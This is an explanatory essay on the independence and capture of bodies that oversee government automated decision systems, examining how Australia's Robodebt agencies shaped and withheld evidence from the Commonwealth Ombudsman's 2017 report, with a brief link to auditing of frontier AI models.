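# Independence and capture of bodies that oversee government automated decisions, and the lessons for frontier AI evaluators

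## What does it mean for an overseer to be independent, or captured?

Governments use automated systems to decide, or help officials decide, who receives a benefit, who owes the state money and who gets a service. Some systems apply fixed rules to stored records, and others score people using statistical patterns in past cases. In both kinds, a single fault can affect everyone whose records pass through the system. Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by averaging annual income. Hundreds of thousands of people received debt notices before a court case ended the practice (Abeyratna, 2023, *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’*).

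People on the receiving end can seldom see how such a system reached its result, so they depend on outside bodies to check it. An overseer is any body with the task of checking a system it does not run. The agency or company that runs the system and answers for it is the system owner. Overseers' powers vary from country to country, but the usual pattern is this:

| Overseer | Task | What it can compel | What lies beyond its power to order |
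|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Investigates complaints of bad administration | Documents, witnesses, explanations | A remedy, or a change to the system |
| Auditor-general | Examines how public bodies spend money and run programmes | Documents and information | Changes to the programme, in most countries |
| Data protection authority | Enforces privacy law | In the European Union, an end to unlawful handling of personal data | Changes that privacy law does not require |
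| Tribunal | Hears appeals against individual decisions | A new decision in the case before it | Redesign of the system behind the decision |
| Task force | Studies a subject for the government or legislature that set it up | Usually nothing | Everything it proposes |
| Hired reviewer | Examines a system under contract | Whatever the contract grants | Everything it proposes |

Bodies with binding powers tend to act late. Abeyratna notes that Australian courts can set aside an unlawful decision, but only after somebody brings them a dispute. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, can start an investigation without a complaint (an own-motion investigation) and demand documents and witnesses, but cannot cancel a debt. An ombudsman's influence therefore depends on the content of the published findings and whether people believe them. Much the same is true of auditors,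 task forces and hired reviewers.

### Six conditions of independence

The independence of a body that can only make recommendations depends on who controls six things: its appointments and tenure, its money, its choice of questions, its access to evidence, the wording of its findings, and their publication. Two international standards cover most of these. The *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), usually called the Venice Principles, come from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional matters. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* covers supreme audit institutions (SAIs), which are national audit offices. INTOSAI, their world organisation, endorsed it in 2007 and reissued it with editorial changes in 2019.

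The Venice Commission prefers that parliament elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, for a single term of at least seven years. Removal should require narrow grounds, such as incapacity or misconduct, and a majority at least as large as the one needed for election. INTOSAI also wants fixed terms, long enough that auditors need not fear retaliation. A government can evade these safeguards without dismissing anyone, for instance by leaving the post vacant, or by appointing an acting ombudsman who hopes to stay and renewing the appointment one year at a time.

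Control over funding is a less visible way to influence an overseer. The Venice Commission would forbid cuts to an ombudsman's budget during the financial year unless other state institutions are cut too, and INTOSAI gives auditors a right of appeal to the legislature when funds run short. A budget that stays flat while complaints double would breach neither rule on its face. The problem is worse where the body under review chooses and pays its reviewer, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk settings to work out who should audit the most capable AI models. It classes auditee-paid reviewers as prone to leniency because they want the next contract. That is an idealised profile drawn from the auditing literature, and the paper's case studies did not measure it.

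Both standards protect an overseer's freedom to choose what to examine. An ombudsman should take no instructions from any authority and should be able to investigate on his or her own initiative, and auditors should select their own topics. But unless legislation requires otherwise, INTOSAI limits auditors to examining how a government carries out a policy, not the policy itself. An overseer loses control over what it examines when its terms of reference cover whether staff followed the system's procedures but not whether the system calculated correctly.

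The Venice Principles use their strongest language on access to evidence, and include an enforceable right to all relevant documents, databases and materials, even legally privileged ones. In practice, a system owner may offer a summary of its legal advice or a slide presentation about its software, and an overseer short of time may accept that instead.

The standards differ on who controls the wording of findings. INTOSAI holds that auditors are free to decide the content of their reports, taking the audited body's views into account "as appropriate". IDI's *What is SAI independence*, a guide from INTOSAI's development arm, also lists freedom in drafting reports as part of an auditor's functional independence. The Venice Principles contain no express rule on who words an ombudsman's findings or who may see a draft. The closest rule is the ban on instructions, but an ombudsman could accept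 any number of suggestions without breaching it. Successive suggestions can therefore turn a draft finding that a system miscalculates payments into a remark that the system would benefit from refinement.

Publication is the last of the six. The Venice Commission requires that an ombudsman's reports be public. INTOSAI leaves the timing of reports to the auditor unless the law sets a date. If a minister must table a report in parliament before anyone can read it, the minister can hold it back until after an election.

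No overseer has all of this. INTOSAI concedes that no audit institution meets all of its provisions, and that state institutions cannot be absolutely independent. It also asks for both a legal framework and the "de facto" application of that framework. This points to the difference between formal independence, which is what the law or a contract grants, and practical independence, which is how freely the overseer acts. An overseer can have either one without the other. Stein and colleagues call the high independence of publicly appointed auditors only potential, since many have conflicts of interest such as consulting work. Conversely, a task force with no legal powers may publish a blunt report because its members have secure jobs elsewhere. Judging practical independence requires looking at conduct: how often the overseer uses its compulsory powers, whether it takes up subjects the system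 owner would rather avoid, and whether it has ever published a finding over the owner's objection.

### Theories of capture

Capture, broadly, is a lasting bias in an overseer's work towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. The idea comes from the study of business regulation, above all from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971). Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms try to acquire, whereas many economists then assumed that governments regulated industries to correct market failures. The state's coercive power can benefit an industry through subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products, or fixed prices. Each consumer loses too little to have much reason to study the matter, while the firms have a lot at stake and are few enough to organise. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily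 for" the industry's benefit.

Stigler's evidence was thin. Part of it was a comparison of truck weight limits across American states, which found tighter limits where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, offer another explanation, that states with long rail hauls may simply be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. The theory also fitted badly with the deregulation of American airlines and trucking a few years later. In a collection of reassessments, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, the economist Sam Peltzman argues that industries often resist a new regulator but play a large part in its work once it exists. On this view, the "strong form" of the theory soon gave way to one of bargaining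 among several interests. The theory's surviving point is that the regulated industry always gets a hearing, while other groups have to organise to get one.

Stigler's conclusion about how to reform the regulation of American railways bears directly on the six conditions. He thought it useless to preach to the commissioners or to the people who appointed them. Getting a different commission, he argued, would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the railways.

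Bagg, a political theorist, argues that public institutions need protection against capture from public as well as private sources. Part of Stigler's reasoning also applies when the body under review is a government department. The department's staff may deal with the ombudsman's office every week, whereas the people who receive the department's letters are scattered and often do not know that others have the same problem. But officials have a minister's programme, a budget and their own reputations to protect rather than profits, and these motives are harder to trace than money.

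Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people use the word far too freely. They reserve it for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards itself, and they allow that other interests can do the same. Anyone alleging capture should show three things:

- an account of the public interest definite enough that someone could prove it wrong;
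- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest;
- intent and action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A benefit to the industry does little on its own to prove capture, since it could come from drift, coincidence, a mistake or good regulation. One cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president that the new federal commission would grow more inclined to "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it records only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter.

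Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if it leaves the public no better off than it would be without regulation, and weak otherwise. They call it corrosive when firms want weaker rules or enforcement rather than rules that keep competitors out. Corrosive capture is the closest match for overseers of automated systems, because a system's owner benefits from a lenient report. Defining the public interest, the hardest part of the test, may be easier here than in most fields. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the intent of statutes as a stand-in, and an overseer can compare a benefits system's decisions with the statute it operates under.

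The requirement of intent is more contentious. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains that American agencies must by law consider everything that interested parties submit while making a rule. Well-funded parties send so many letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions that groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, leaving the agency with the parties that remain. According to Wagner, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure, and even when the dominant parties do not intend to manipulate anyone. A case without intent would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, but the result for the public could be identical. Overseers of automated systems can also face the opposite problem, because the system owner holds nearly all the evidence and can send too little of it.

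Overseers can also be captured by coming to share the outlook of those they oversee. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and finds that bribery and self-interest only partly explain it. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people whom they see as their own kind, rank above themselves, or know socially. Experiments have found similar tendencies. People sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group, and players whom researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers, although the labels were effectively random. The experiments don't prove that these tendencies decided any particular banking rule, and Kwak accepts that such proof will usually be impossible. The same mechanism could plausibly affect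 an ombudsman's office whose staff are civil servants investigating other civil servants.

### Telling capture from other failures

Suppose an overseer publishes a report repeating a system owner's mistaken claim that the system's calculations are accurate. Readers cannot tell from the report alone what went wrong. The overseer may be captured. It may have shown deference, meaning it accepted the owner's account without testing it, perhaps only once, out of haste or courtesy. The owner may have deceived it by withholding or falsifying records. Or nobody on the staff may have known enough law or statistics to spot the error.

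Most of the evidence that separates these explanations is in the working files. Investigators can detect deception by comparing what the owner knew with what it handed over. If the owner held legal advice against the scheme, was clearly asked for it and replied that none existed, the main fault is the owner's. If the overseer never asked, or asked and let the matter drop, deference is more likely, especially if its own staff had written down doubts. A lack of skill should produce errors both for and against the agencies under review, and should affect reports on weak agencies as much as reports on powerful ones. It is a poor excuse if the overseer could have paid for an outside expert but didn't hire one.

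Establishing capture takes a series of lenient reports, because a single one cannot show a lasting bias. The evidence is stronger if drafts show that changes made at the owner's request nearly always favoured the owner. Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require messages or testimony showing that the owner's staff set out to soften the findings and that their efforts had an effect. The explanations can overlap, since an understaffed office defers because testing takes time, and an office that defers is easy to deceive. They still call for different remedies, because more analysts will not help much if the head of the office depends on the minister for reappointment.

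### Why the body under review sees the draft

Contact between an overseer and a system owner is not by itself evidence of capture. An investigator has to interview officials and ask how the system works. Fairness also requires giving a body the chance to see and answer public criticism of it, since a wrong finding can end careers or halt a service people depend on. The overseer therefore shows the body a draft so that it can correct factual errors. This factual-accuracy check also protects the overseer, because one wrong date or misread table gives the owner a reason to dismiss the whole report.

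Fact and judgement are hard to separate. A system's error rate, for example, depends on whether a debt that the agency later reduced counts as an error. A system owner can argue for its own definition in good faith, and a tired drafter can accept it as a factual correction. In a legitimate exchange, the owner supplies evidence for each change, the overseer decides what to alter and records why, and the published report includes any remaining disagreement as the owner's response. INTOSAI's phrase "as appropriate" leaves the decision about what to alter with the auditor. INTOSAI separately warns in its declaration against audit staff growing too close to the bodies they audit.

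Even a scrupulous check of the draft favors the system's owner. The people the system has wronged do not usually receive the draft, so the overseer hears last from the owner before publication.

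## How did the department shape the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt?

Richard Glenn, then Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, released a report on Robodebt in April 2017. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the scheme, had already commented on an outline, proposed edits to a draft and suggested wording for recommendations. Such exchanges normally remain unpublished, but these became public because a Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, later collected the emails and questioned the people involved. The emails show what DHS wanted from the report more clearly than how much of it DHS got.

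### How averaging created a debt

Robodebt compared the fortnightly earnings that people on income support had reported to DHS with their employers' figures, which the Australian Taxation Office normally held as an annual total. The system spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the year, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission explains in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its report on six people involved in the scheme. If the averaged amount for a fortnight was higher than the income the person had reported, DHS asked for an explanation, and it demanded repayment from anyone who could not show that the reported figure was right.

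Under social security law, however, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on income in that fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing. Assume, for illustration, that a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and that each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents (the taper). The woman had no earnings while on benefit, so she was entitled to the full payment and owes nothing. But her annual income is $13,000, and dividing it by 26 gives $500 for every fortnight, including those on benefit:

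- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: 50% × ($500 − $100) = $200
- Supposed debt: 13 × $200 = $2,600

The system often added a ten per cent recovery fee, which would bring her bill to $2,860.

Averaging can also produce a debt that is too small. For example, a man who stays on benefit all year, earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and reports none of it is overpaid by 13 × $450, or $5,850. Averaging gives 26 × $200, or $5,200, because it applies the free area to all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, accepted that the errors ran in both directions.

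In practice the system averaged income over the employment period that the employer had reported to the tax office, so the first example assumes that the employer's dates covered the whole year. Glenn describes how easily such dates could mislead. A student might work for two weeks in every holiday, and the employer might report one unbroken period from the first shift to the last.

DHS had used averaging for decades, but sparingly. Its compliance officers used to investigate about 20,000 cases a year, asking the person for payslips and then using legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. DHS guidelines permitted averaging only after officers had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. The automated system, officially called the Online Compliance Intervention, went into full operation in September 2016, and DHS expected it to make about 783,000 interventions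 in 2016–17. DHS stopped asking employers for records, and the system averaged income by default when people did not reply, left gaps in their answers or accepted the tax office's figure.

### The outline and the "co-write" email

Complaints rose sharply, and the office opened an own-motion investigation on 10 January 2017, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The office's staff had doubts about the law from the start. Notes of an early briefing, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, record that DHS claimed averaging was "not new" and would send the legal provision it believed allowed the practice.

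The office soon narrowed its inquiry. On 16 January its staff met the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the policy and the law behind the scheme. A DHS official who attended, Scott Britton, wrote that the investigators were "comfortable with the policy position" and would focus on implementation. They planned to discuss issues with DHS early, as auditors might, and to work from a DHS building alongside its audit staff. Britton's account may reflect what he hoped to hear, but the published report also contains no comment on the policy rationale.

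On 30 January Louise Macleod, a senior assistant ombudsman, emailed DHS an outline of the report with initial observations and recommendations. She invited comments before her team had written most of the text. Late that afternoon Michael Robinson of DHS told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He reasoned that the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and that, if DHS put suggested wording under their dot points, they could do "a quick copy and paste" wherever the two sides agreed or at least did not flatly disagree. He added that DHS's specialists could correct any misunderstandings the investigators had.

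The email has become the best-known document in the affair. It is a forecast by an official with a stake in the outcome, much like Olney's letter about the railway commission. Robinson wrote it before there was a full draft to edit, so its value as evidence depends on what DHS did next.

On 2 February, the day before DHS met with the Ombudsman's office, Jonathan Hutson, a senior DHS official, told colleagues that the aim was to reduce the Ombudsman's areas of concern and "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Glenn wanted a report based on evidence, so Hutson could reasonably object to some remarks in the outline that he thought came from incorrect press stories. But he also objected to words such as "improve" and "clarify", because they implied that something was wrong with the system. He wrote that DHS's position was that nothing was wrong with it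 as designed.

His colleague Malisa Golightly agreed. She wanted DHS to correct what she called many factual errors, and to challenge the premises that the system was not working and that digital services were bad for customers. She wrote that the investigators "need to stick to their scope and remit". Officials worked on the department's response until the early hours of 3 February.

The published report draws on that day's meeting, partly in ways that did not favour DHS. Glenn cites a statement from 3 February that DHS had averaged income since the early 1980s. He also cites DHS's answer to a request arising from the meeting, in which it admitted that it had never modelled how many debts averaging would overstate. Macleod's team was still asking DHS awkward questions while DHS was offering it wording.

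### The March drafts and the missing text on legality

The exhibits of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme include tracked-changes drafts dated 20 and 23 March. The second came with an email marked "For review". Another exhibit records that DHS met the Ombudsman's office on 24 March. A further draft followed on 28 March. By then the exchange had extended to the wording of individual passages, and one email in the Commission's collection has the subject line "Revised Wording 3.36". A letter to the Ombudsman about the report is dated 5 April, two days before the date on the final version.

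Jason McNamara, who headed audit at DHS in early 2017, answered questions about these edits at a hearing in December 2022. Counsel showed him several that appeared to play down the scheme's harmful effects, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). Asked whether one was meant to make a sentence less scathing, he replied, "Yes, definitely". He readily admitted trying to influence the Ombudsman, and the hearing was told that DHS had also contributed to the recommendations. This evidence is stronger than Robinson's email because it connects an intention to soften the report with particular changes to the draft. InDaily did not report how many changes the Ombudsman's office accepted.

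The most important change was the removal of questions about whether the scheme was lawful. The New Daily (2023) reported that these questions were in a draft of the report but not in the final version. According to The Canberra Times, Macleod told the Royal Commission that her team had concerns about averaging but that she could not persuade Glenn, her superior, to include them in the final report. Her evidence suggests that DHS did not remove the questions about lawfulness.

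Glenn said in evidence that he should have referred DHS to a tribunal because he was unsure that the scheme was lawful (InDaily, *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry*, 2023). Officials had withheld documents that would have deepened his doubts. Even without those documents, his office had misgivings and wrote them into a draft, but Glenn published the report without them.

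Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the office's work deserved strong criticism, but asks whether its silence on the law was a mistake the Ombudsman was entitled to make. An ombudsman has reason to be restrained, because it cannot settle a point of law and wrongly casting doubt on a large programme would have serious consequences. But Glenn's report openly discusses another legal doubt. Officials were supposed to consider whether a person had a reasonable excuse before charging the ten per cent fee, but in some cases the system charged it automatically. Glenn set out the safeguards and wrote that only the courts could decide whether they were adequate. He could have discussed the lawfulness of averaging in the same way, without claiming to know the answer.

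### What the report criticised and what it endorsed

Glenn's report, published on 10 April 2017, is seriously critical of DHS. It faults letters that left out the compliance helpline number and asked people to "confirm" their income, which could suggest that DHS needed only a correct annual total. It also finds the online system confusing, the staff poorly trained and the testing inadequate. One complainant, Ms D, had worked casually for three employers. She had her payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. The system gave her a debt of $2,203.24, which fell to $332.21 after an officer used her payslips.

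The report's eight recommendations include clearer letters, more help for vulnerable people and a full evaluation before any expansion. One recommendation, contrary to the scheme's design, was that DHS use its legal powers to get income records for people who had genuinely tried to get them and failed. None called for DHS to stop averaging income. Instead, the report said letters and screens should explain that DHS would average income and that the resulting debts might be less accurate.

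Glenn examined the system's business rules, the coded instructions for calculating a debt, and wrote that "we are satisfied the debts raised by the OCI are accurate", given what DHS knew when it made each decision. That qualification removes most of the statement's meaning. In the earlier example, DHS has an annual total of $13,000 and no fortnightly figures, and a debt of $2,600 is an accurate calculation from that information even though the person owes nothing.

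The report contains evidence of the problem in a footnote, which lists five debts that changed after complaints or reassessment. Together they fell from $16,211.04 to $1,209.79, a drop of more than 92 per cent. These were complainants' cases, so they don't show how often averaging went wrong across the scheme. Nobody could show that, because DHS had done no modelling. Glenn acknowledged that DHS could not say how many debts were too high or by how much, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample. That acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with being satisfied that the debts were accurate.

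Glenn also took comfort from the fact that about 20 per cent of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the discrepancy. Critics called this an error rate. Glenn disagreed, and noted that the older manual process had produced similar proportions, between 17 and 26 per cent. But the figure does not measure the accuracy of the debts that DHS went on to raise, including those of people who never replied. The comparison with the manual process is also weak, because that process had concentrated on the cases with the highest risk of overpayment, and the automated system took on the rest. A larger share of these remaining cases should have ended in no debt, as the report notes in a footnote. An unchanged proportion might therefore mean that the system was finding debts where a human investigator would have found none.

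The report's broadest endorsement concerns the law. Glenn wrote that the business rules were comprehensive and "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". The sentence comes from a passage about unusual kinds of income, such as leave and termination payments, and the next paragraph warns that the calculation relies on people entering their income correctly. Few readers would have read it that narrowly. Nine years later, even the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarised the report as determining that the system was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements.

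Yet three paragraphs later, Glenn explains that entitlement depends on income in each fortnight and that tax data normally lacks the detail to assess it. He then quotes DHS's own guideline, which warned that averaging could give incorrect results and that a legally recoverable debt required evidence. The main elements of a case against averaging were all on one page of an appendix, but the conclusion was missing.

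Several passages resemble positions that DHS officials had taken in January and February:

| DHS officials' position | Published report |
|---|---|
| Averaging is not new | DHS had always averaged tax data, but its guidelines kept this for last-resort cases |
| The outline relied on incorrect press stories | Journalists and community groups made inaccurate statements, partly because DHS had communicated badly |
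| Words such as "improve" suggest that something is wrong | Headings introduce recommendations to "further improve" the system |
| Nothing is wrong with the system as designed | The business rules are sound, and the problems lie in planning, communication and support |

These similarities do not prove that DHS wrote the passages. The investigators could have reached some of the same views themselves, and the first two rows include criticism that DHS was unlikely to volunteer. Hutson also failed to remove the subject of accuracy, which has its own section. But DHS did obtain a section that expressed satisfaction with the method that produced overstated debts, even as it raised concern about the debts themselves.

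### The Royal Commission's verdict

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In findings quoted by The Canberra Times, it concluded that the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy which enabled it to continue" "through abstention from comment and a lack of clarity". The Commission said that "the 2017 own motion investigation did more harm than good", and that people who wanted the scheme to continue unexamined had gained a shield against criticism from advocacy groups, the media and political opponents.

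The Commission also found that Glenn had taken none of the possible steps to have the question of legality resolved, but said this "should not have prevented him from including the draft legality text". These findings hold the Ombudsman responsible for what he left out or left unclear, and they do not depend on whether DHS proposed any edits.

McNamara rejected the idea that DHS had compromised the Ombudsman's neutrality. In evidence reported by InDaily, he said that offering suggestions was "quite normal" and that the office was free to refuse them. He was right that the office could refuse, because DHS had no power to dictate the text and Glenn was responsible for everything he published. But if agencies routinely propose softer wording for findings about themselves, the problem may extend to other reports whose drafts nobody has examined. When McNamara applied for a senior post at the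 Treasury, he also told the recruiters that he had "shaped" the Ombudsman's report. He may have been exaggerating, as applicants do, but he evidently saw his part as more than correcting mistakes.

### Where correction became co-writing

Much of the contact between the two bodies was ordinary fact-checking. On 24 March, the day of the meeting about the draft, DHS supplied the estimate of 783,000 interventions, which Glenn needed from DHS because nobody else had it. Explaining how the 20 per cent figure arose was also legitimate, even if Glenn should have questioned what it proved. Golightly was entitled to object to factual errors, provided DHS produced evidence of them.

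The arrangement was riskier than a normal factual-accuracy check because DHS saw proposed findings and recommendations on 30 January, before the investigators had settled their own text. A body that receives dot points instead of a finished draft can influence what the overseer concludes, rather than just challenge it afterwards, especially when the overseer is in a hurry. Macleod may have shared the outline to save time and avoid misunderstandings, and overseers often have good reason to do so. But it also gave DHS a chance to influence the findings, which Robinson recognised within hours.

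By 2 February, DHS had moved from correcting the report to co-writing it. No fact about the system could show that "improve" was the wrong word, and wanting to remove the sections on accuracy and fairness goes well beyond correcting them. The Ombudsman's office took part in co-writing if it accepted a change that only softened a criticism, because it was then publishing the department's judgement as its own. The edit McNamara described was such a change. According to Macleod's evidence and the Royal Commission's finding, removing the legality text was Glenn's decision, so on that account it was not co-writing.

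To sort the remaining edits, we would need a record of who proposed each change and why the office accepted it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with agencies during own-motion investigations. DHS already had a proper place to argue its side in 2017, because the published report includes nine appendix pages for agencies' responses. Readers could compare those pages with Glenn's findings, but they could not tell which words in the findings had come from DHS, or that an earlier draft had questioned whether the scheme was lawful.

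## Why did the Ombudsman not establish that Robodebt was unlawful?

A draft of Glenn's report from 10 March 2017 had an appendix on legality that he left out of the final version. In it, Macleod and her legal team examined how the system averaged income and concluded that no statute authorised it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) describes this appendix and calls its removal unexplained. So the Ombudsman's own staff had the right answer a month before publication. By then, DSS officials had also given them a false account of the department's legal advice, and it is hard to work out how much that deception mattered.

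### The 2014 warning and the 2017 reassurance

DSS lawyers advised on averaging in December 2014, while DHS was still developing the scheme. The Royal Commission summarised the advice as a warning that averaging might not be consistent with social security legislation. DSS later described it more strongly to the Ombudsman, saying its lawyers had advised that the legislation would not support the practice. In early 2015 DSS officials told DHS that the plan would need a change in the law, and a DHS brief to ministers dated 12 February 2015 recorded this.

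Parliament never changed the law. On 27 February 2015 Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, told DSS officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. The NACC found that he deliberately misled them, and that the revisions he then ordered were cosmetic. Several DSS officials soon realised that the proposal still involved averaging and kept warning DHS. But by late March they or their superiors had accepted, or stopped resisting, DHS's argument that averaging was lawful if people had a chance to respond first. DSS obtained no new legal advice to support this change of position.

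On Sunday 15 January 2017, the day before DSS was due to meet the Ombudsman's staff, a DSS official circulated the 2014 advice to senior colleagues, and DHS told them in a telephone conference that it averaged income only "as a last resort". In the automated system, "a last resort" could mean simply that the person had not replied. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, asked for legal advice on whether averaging as a last resort was lawful.

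Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer, received the request by telephone on 16 January. She recalled her colleague conveying that the department had a business need for some legal justification. That afternoon she told her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". The written question, sent two days later, was whether averaging was lawful as a last resort when the recipient had not said when they earned the income. It did not mention automation or the possibility of asking employers. On 19 January, before Pulford had delivered her advice, a draft briefing for the head of DSS described senior staff as "comfortable that the current process is lawful and clear". The colleague who had asked for the advice later testified that, by the time of that draft, Pulford had told her what the answer would be.

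Pulford answered yes in writing on 24 January. She gave the answer "on a general basis", without details of the source of the income information or the period it covered, and asked her colleagues to treat it that way. The Royal Commission found the advice incorrect and influenced by pressure on its author. It also criticised the advice for citing no legislation or case law and called it "obviously inconsistent" with the 2014 position, according to Lawyers Weekly.

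Pulford thought the two advices were compatible because the first dealt with calculating an accurate debt from full information, and the second with when the department had to act on incomplete information. Her view has some merit, since a mismatch between a person's annual total and their fortnightly reports is a good reason to investigate. But the annual total does not show what the person earned in any particular fortnight, and the law required that figure. General advice about an unspecified last resort also could not establish that it was lawful for a system to average by default in a very large number of cases.

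### Six days without the 2014 advice

The Ombudsman's office had first asked DHS for legal advice. On 24 January, DHS sent several documents about the online process, but none about the method of calculating income. Macleod's office told DHS that the documents assumed a person would make each decision. After a meeting on 3 February, DHS listed what it would supply, including any legal advice "that the department thinks would be useful" to the investigation. A week later, the lawyer responsible for the task listed the same process documents again, although DHS lawyers had drafted notes on the legality of averaging in January.

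Macleod then asked DSS on 19 February for more information about the authority to average income, given DHS's claim that it had always averaged income as a last resort. She also asked for copies of any legal advice DSS had received about averaging income to calculate overpayments, "either in the past or in the context of the OCI" (the scheme's official abbreviation). She wanted a reply within three days.

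Robert Hurman, who was handling the reply at DSS, planned to send only the 2017 advice. When he checked with Pulford, she found the 2014 advice and told him it seemed to be within the request. Hurman disagreed, reasoning that Macleod must want advice only on averaging as a last resort because her email had begun with that. His superior, Russell de Burgh, agreed. Pulford took the question to her branch manager, who thought the request covered both documents because the reason for a request could not narrow its plain language. He was surely right, since the words "in the past" are hard to reconcile with a request for a single document less than a month old.

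Pulford passed this on, but told Hurman that the decision was his. She wrote that the Ombudsman was "only giving an informal request at this stage" and that a formal notice would leave very few grounds for withholding anything.

Hurman and de Burgh gave way. Hurman asked Pulford for a paragraph explaining why the two advices "appear different but don't contradict each other". At 11 am on 23 February he circulated a draft reply enclosing both. The material for the Ombudsman contained only the 2017 advice by the time Wilson approved it at 4.10 pm, writing "Thanks – fine to go". Eleven minutes later DSS sent it to Macleod, with a covering note that mentioned no other advice.

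No document shows who removed the 2014 advice. Pulford wrote on 28 February that she understood the decision had come from "Deputy Secretary level", but she had heard this from Hurman or de Burgh. Wilson at first could not remember making the change. After being shown the emails, she conceded to the NACC that she had probably made it or told somebody else to.

The omission went unchallenged for only one day. On 20 January, DHS had given the Ombudsman's office the ministerial brief of February 2015, containing the statement that DSS had advised that the scheme needed new legislation. On 24 February, Macleod quoted the statement to DSS and asked for the advice behind it, together with "any other notes, documents or emails that relate to this advice". DSS sent her the 2014 advice on 1 March.

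DSS had therefore withheld the document for six days, and the Ombudsman's office had it for almost six weeks before Glenn published. Accounts from the time of the Royal Commission's hearings make this easy to miss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the withholding of documents "extremely disappointing", and *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (The New Daily, 2023) reported that the office had not received key documents about the scheme's possible illegality. Both named DHS as the department responsible. The office never had the complete file, since Macleod first saw emails from 2014 at the hearings, but it had the most important document in time to use it.

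### The false explanation

DSS provided the 2014 advice with an explanation of why it no longer followed it. Hurman wrote the first draft of the explanation, although he had not worked at DSS in 2014 and had no personal knowledge of the events. He wrote that it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the original proposal or DHS had later changed it. Catherine Halbert, whose group had taken over compliance policy in December 2016, thought this was not quite right. She wrote that "two things happened": DHS had adjusted the process, and DSS had come to understand it better. A colleague redrafted the text accordingly, and the new version left out Hurman's statement that the reason was unclear.

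Macleod therefore read that DHS "took DSS' concerns into account and made adjustments", after which DSS no longer thought legislation necessary. She also read that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, because DHS now used averaged income only when it had no other information and had tried to get it from the person. Wilson approved this version after asking for one change, replacing "smoothing" with "apportioning".

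The NACC found the account false. The proposal DSS's lawyers considered in 2014 already gave people a chance to respond before DHS raised a debt, and already applied averaging to those who did not. DHS had made no adjustment that met the lawyers' objection. The instructions the lawyers received in 2014 would have shown this, but DSS did not send them.

### The steps Glenn did not take

Glenn's office made its requests under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, and Pulford's email shows how officials understood the difference between such a request and a formal notice. They felt free to debate what Macleod meant, and the people whose past decisions she was examining made the final decision. A formal notice would have made the omission of 23 February much harder to defend. It might also have produced the DSS emails of March 2015, which directly contradicted the explanation of 1 March by showing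 that officials were still telling DHS that the supposedly revised proposal might need legislation.

The office could have questioned people as well as asking for papers. Halbert told Hurman that she was happy to talk to the Ombudsman's staff. A DHS lawyer who saw DSS's explanation doubted that a meeting of both departments with the Ombudsman would be useful, because the written information was already so detailed. Such a meeting would have been very useful to Macleod, because DHS openly maintained that it had always averaged income, and she could have asked both departments to identify the adjustment that had supposedly satisfied DSS.

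Glenn could also have sought independent legal advice. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission criticised him for neither commissioning it nor recommending that others obtain it, and called this a failure to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation". He had two conflicting advices from DSS and a third view from his own staff, and an outside opinion was the obvious way to choose between them. DHS's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, had recommended a legal review of the whole process in January, and one of her seven questions was whether averaging was lawful, but DHS did not commission the review. When the Commonwealth Solicitor-General finally advised on the scheme in September 2019, he concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation.

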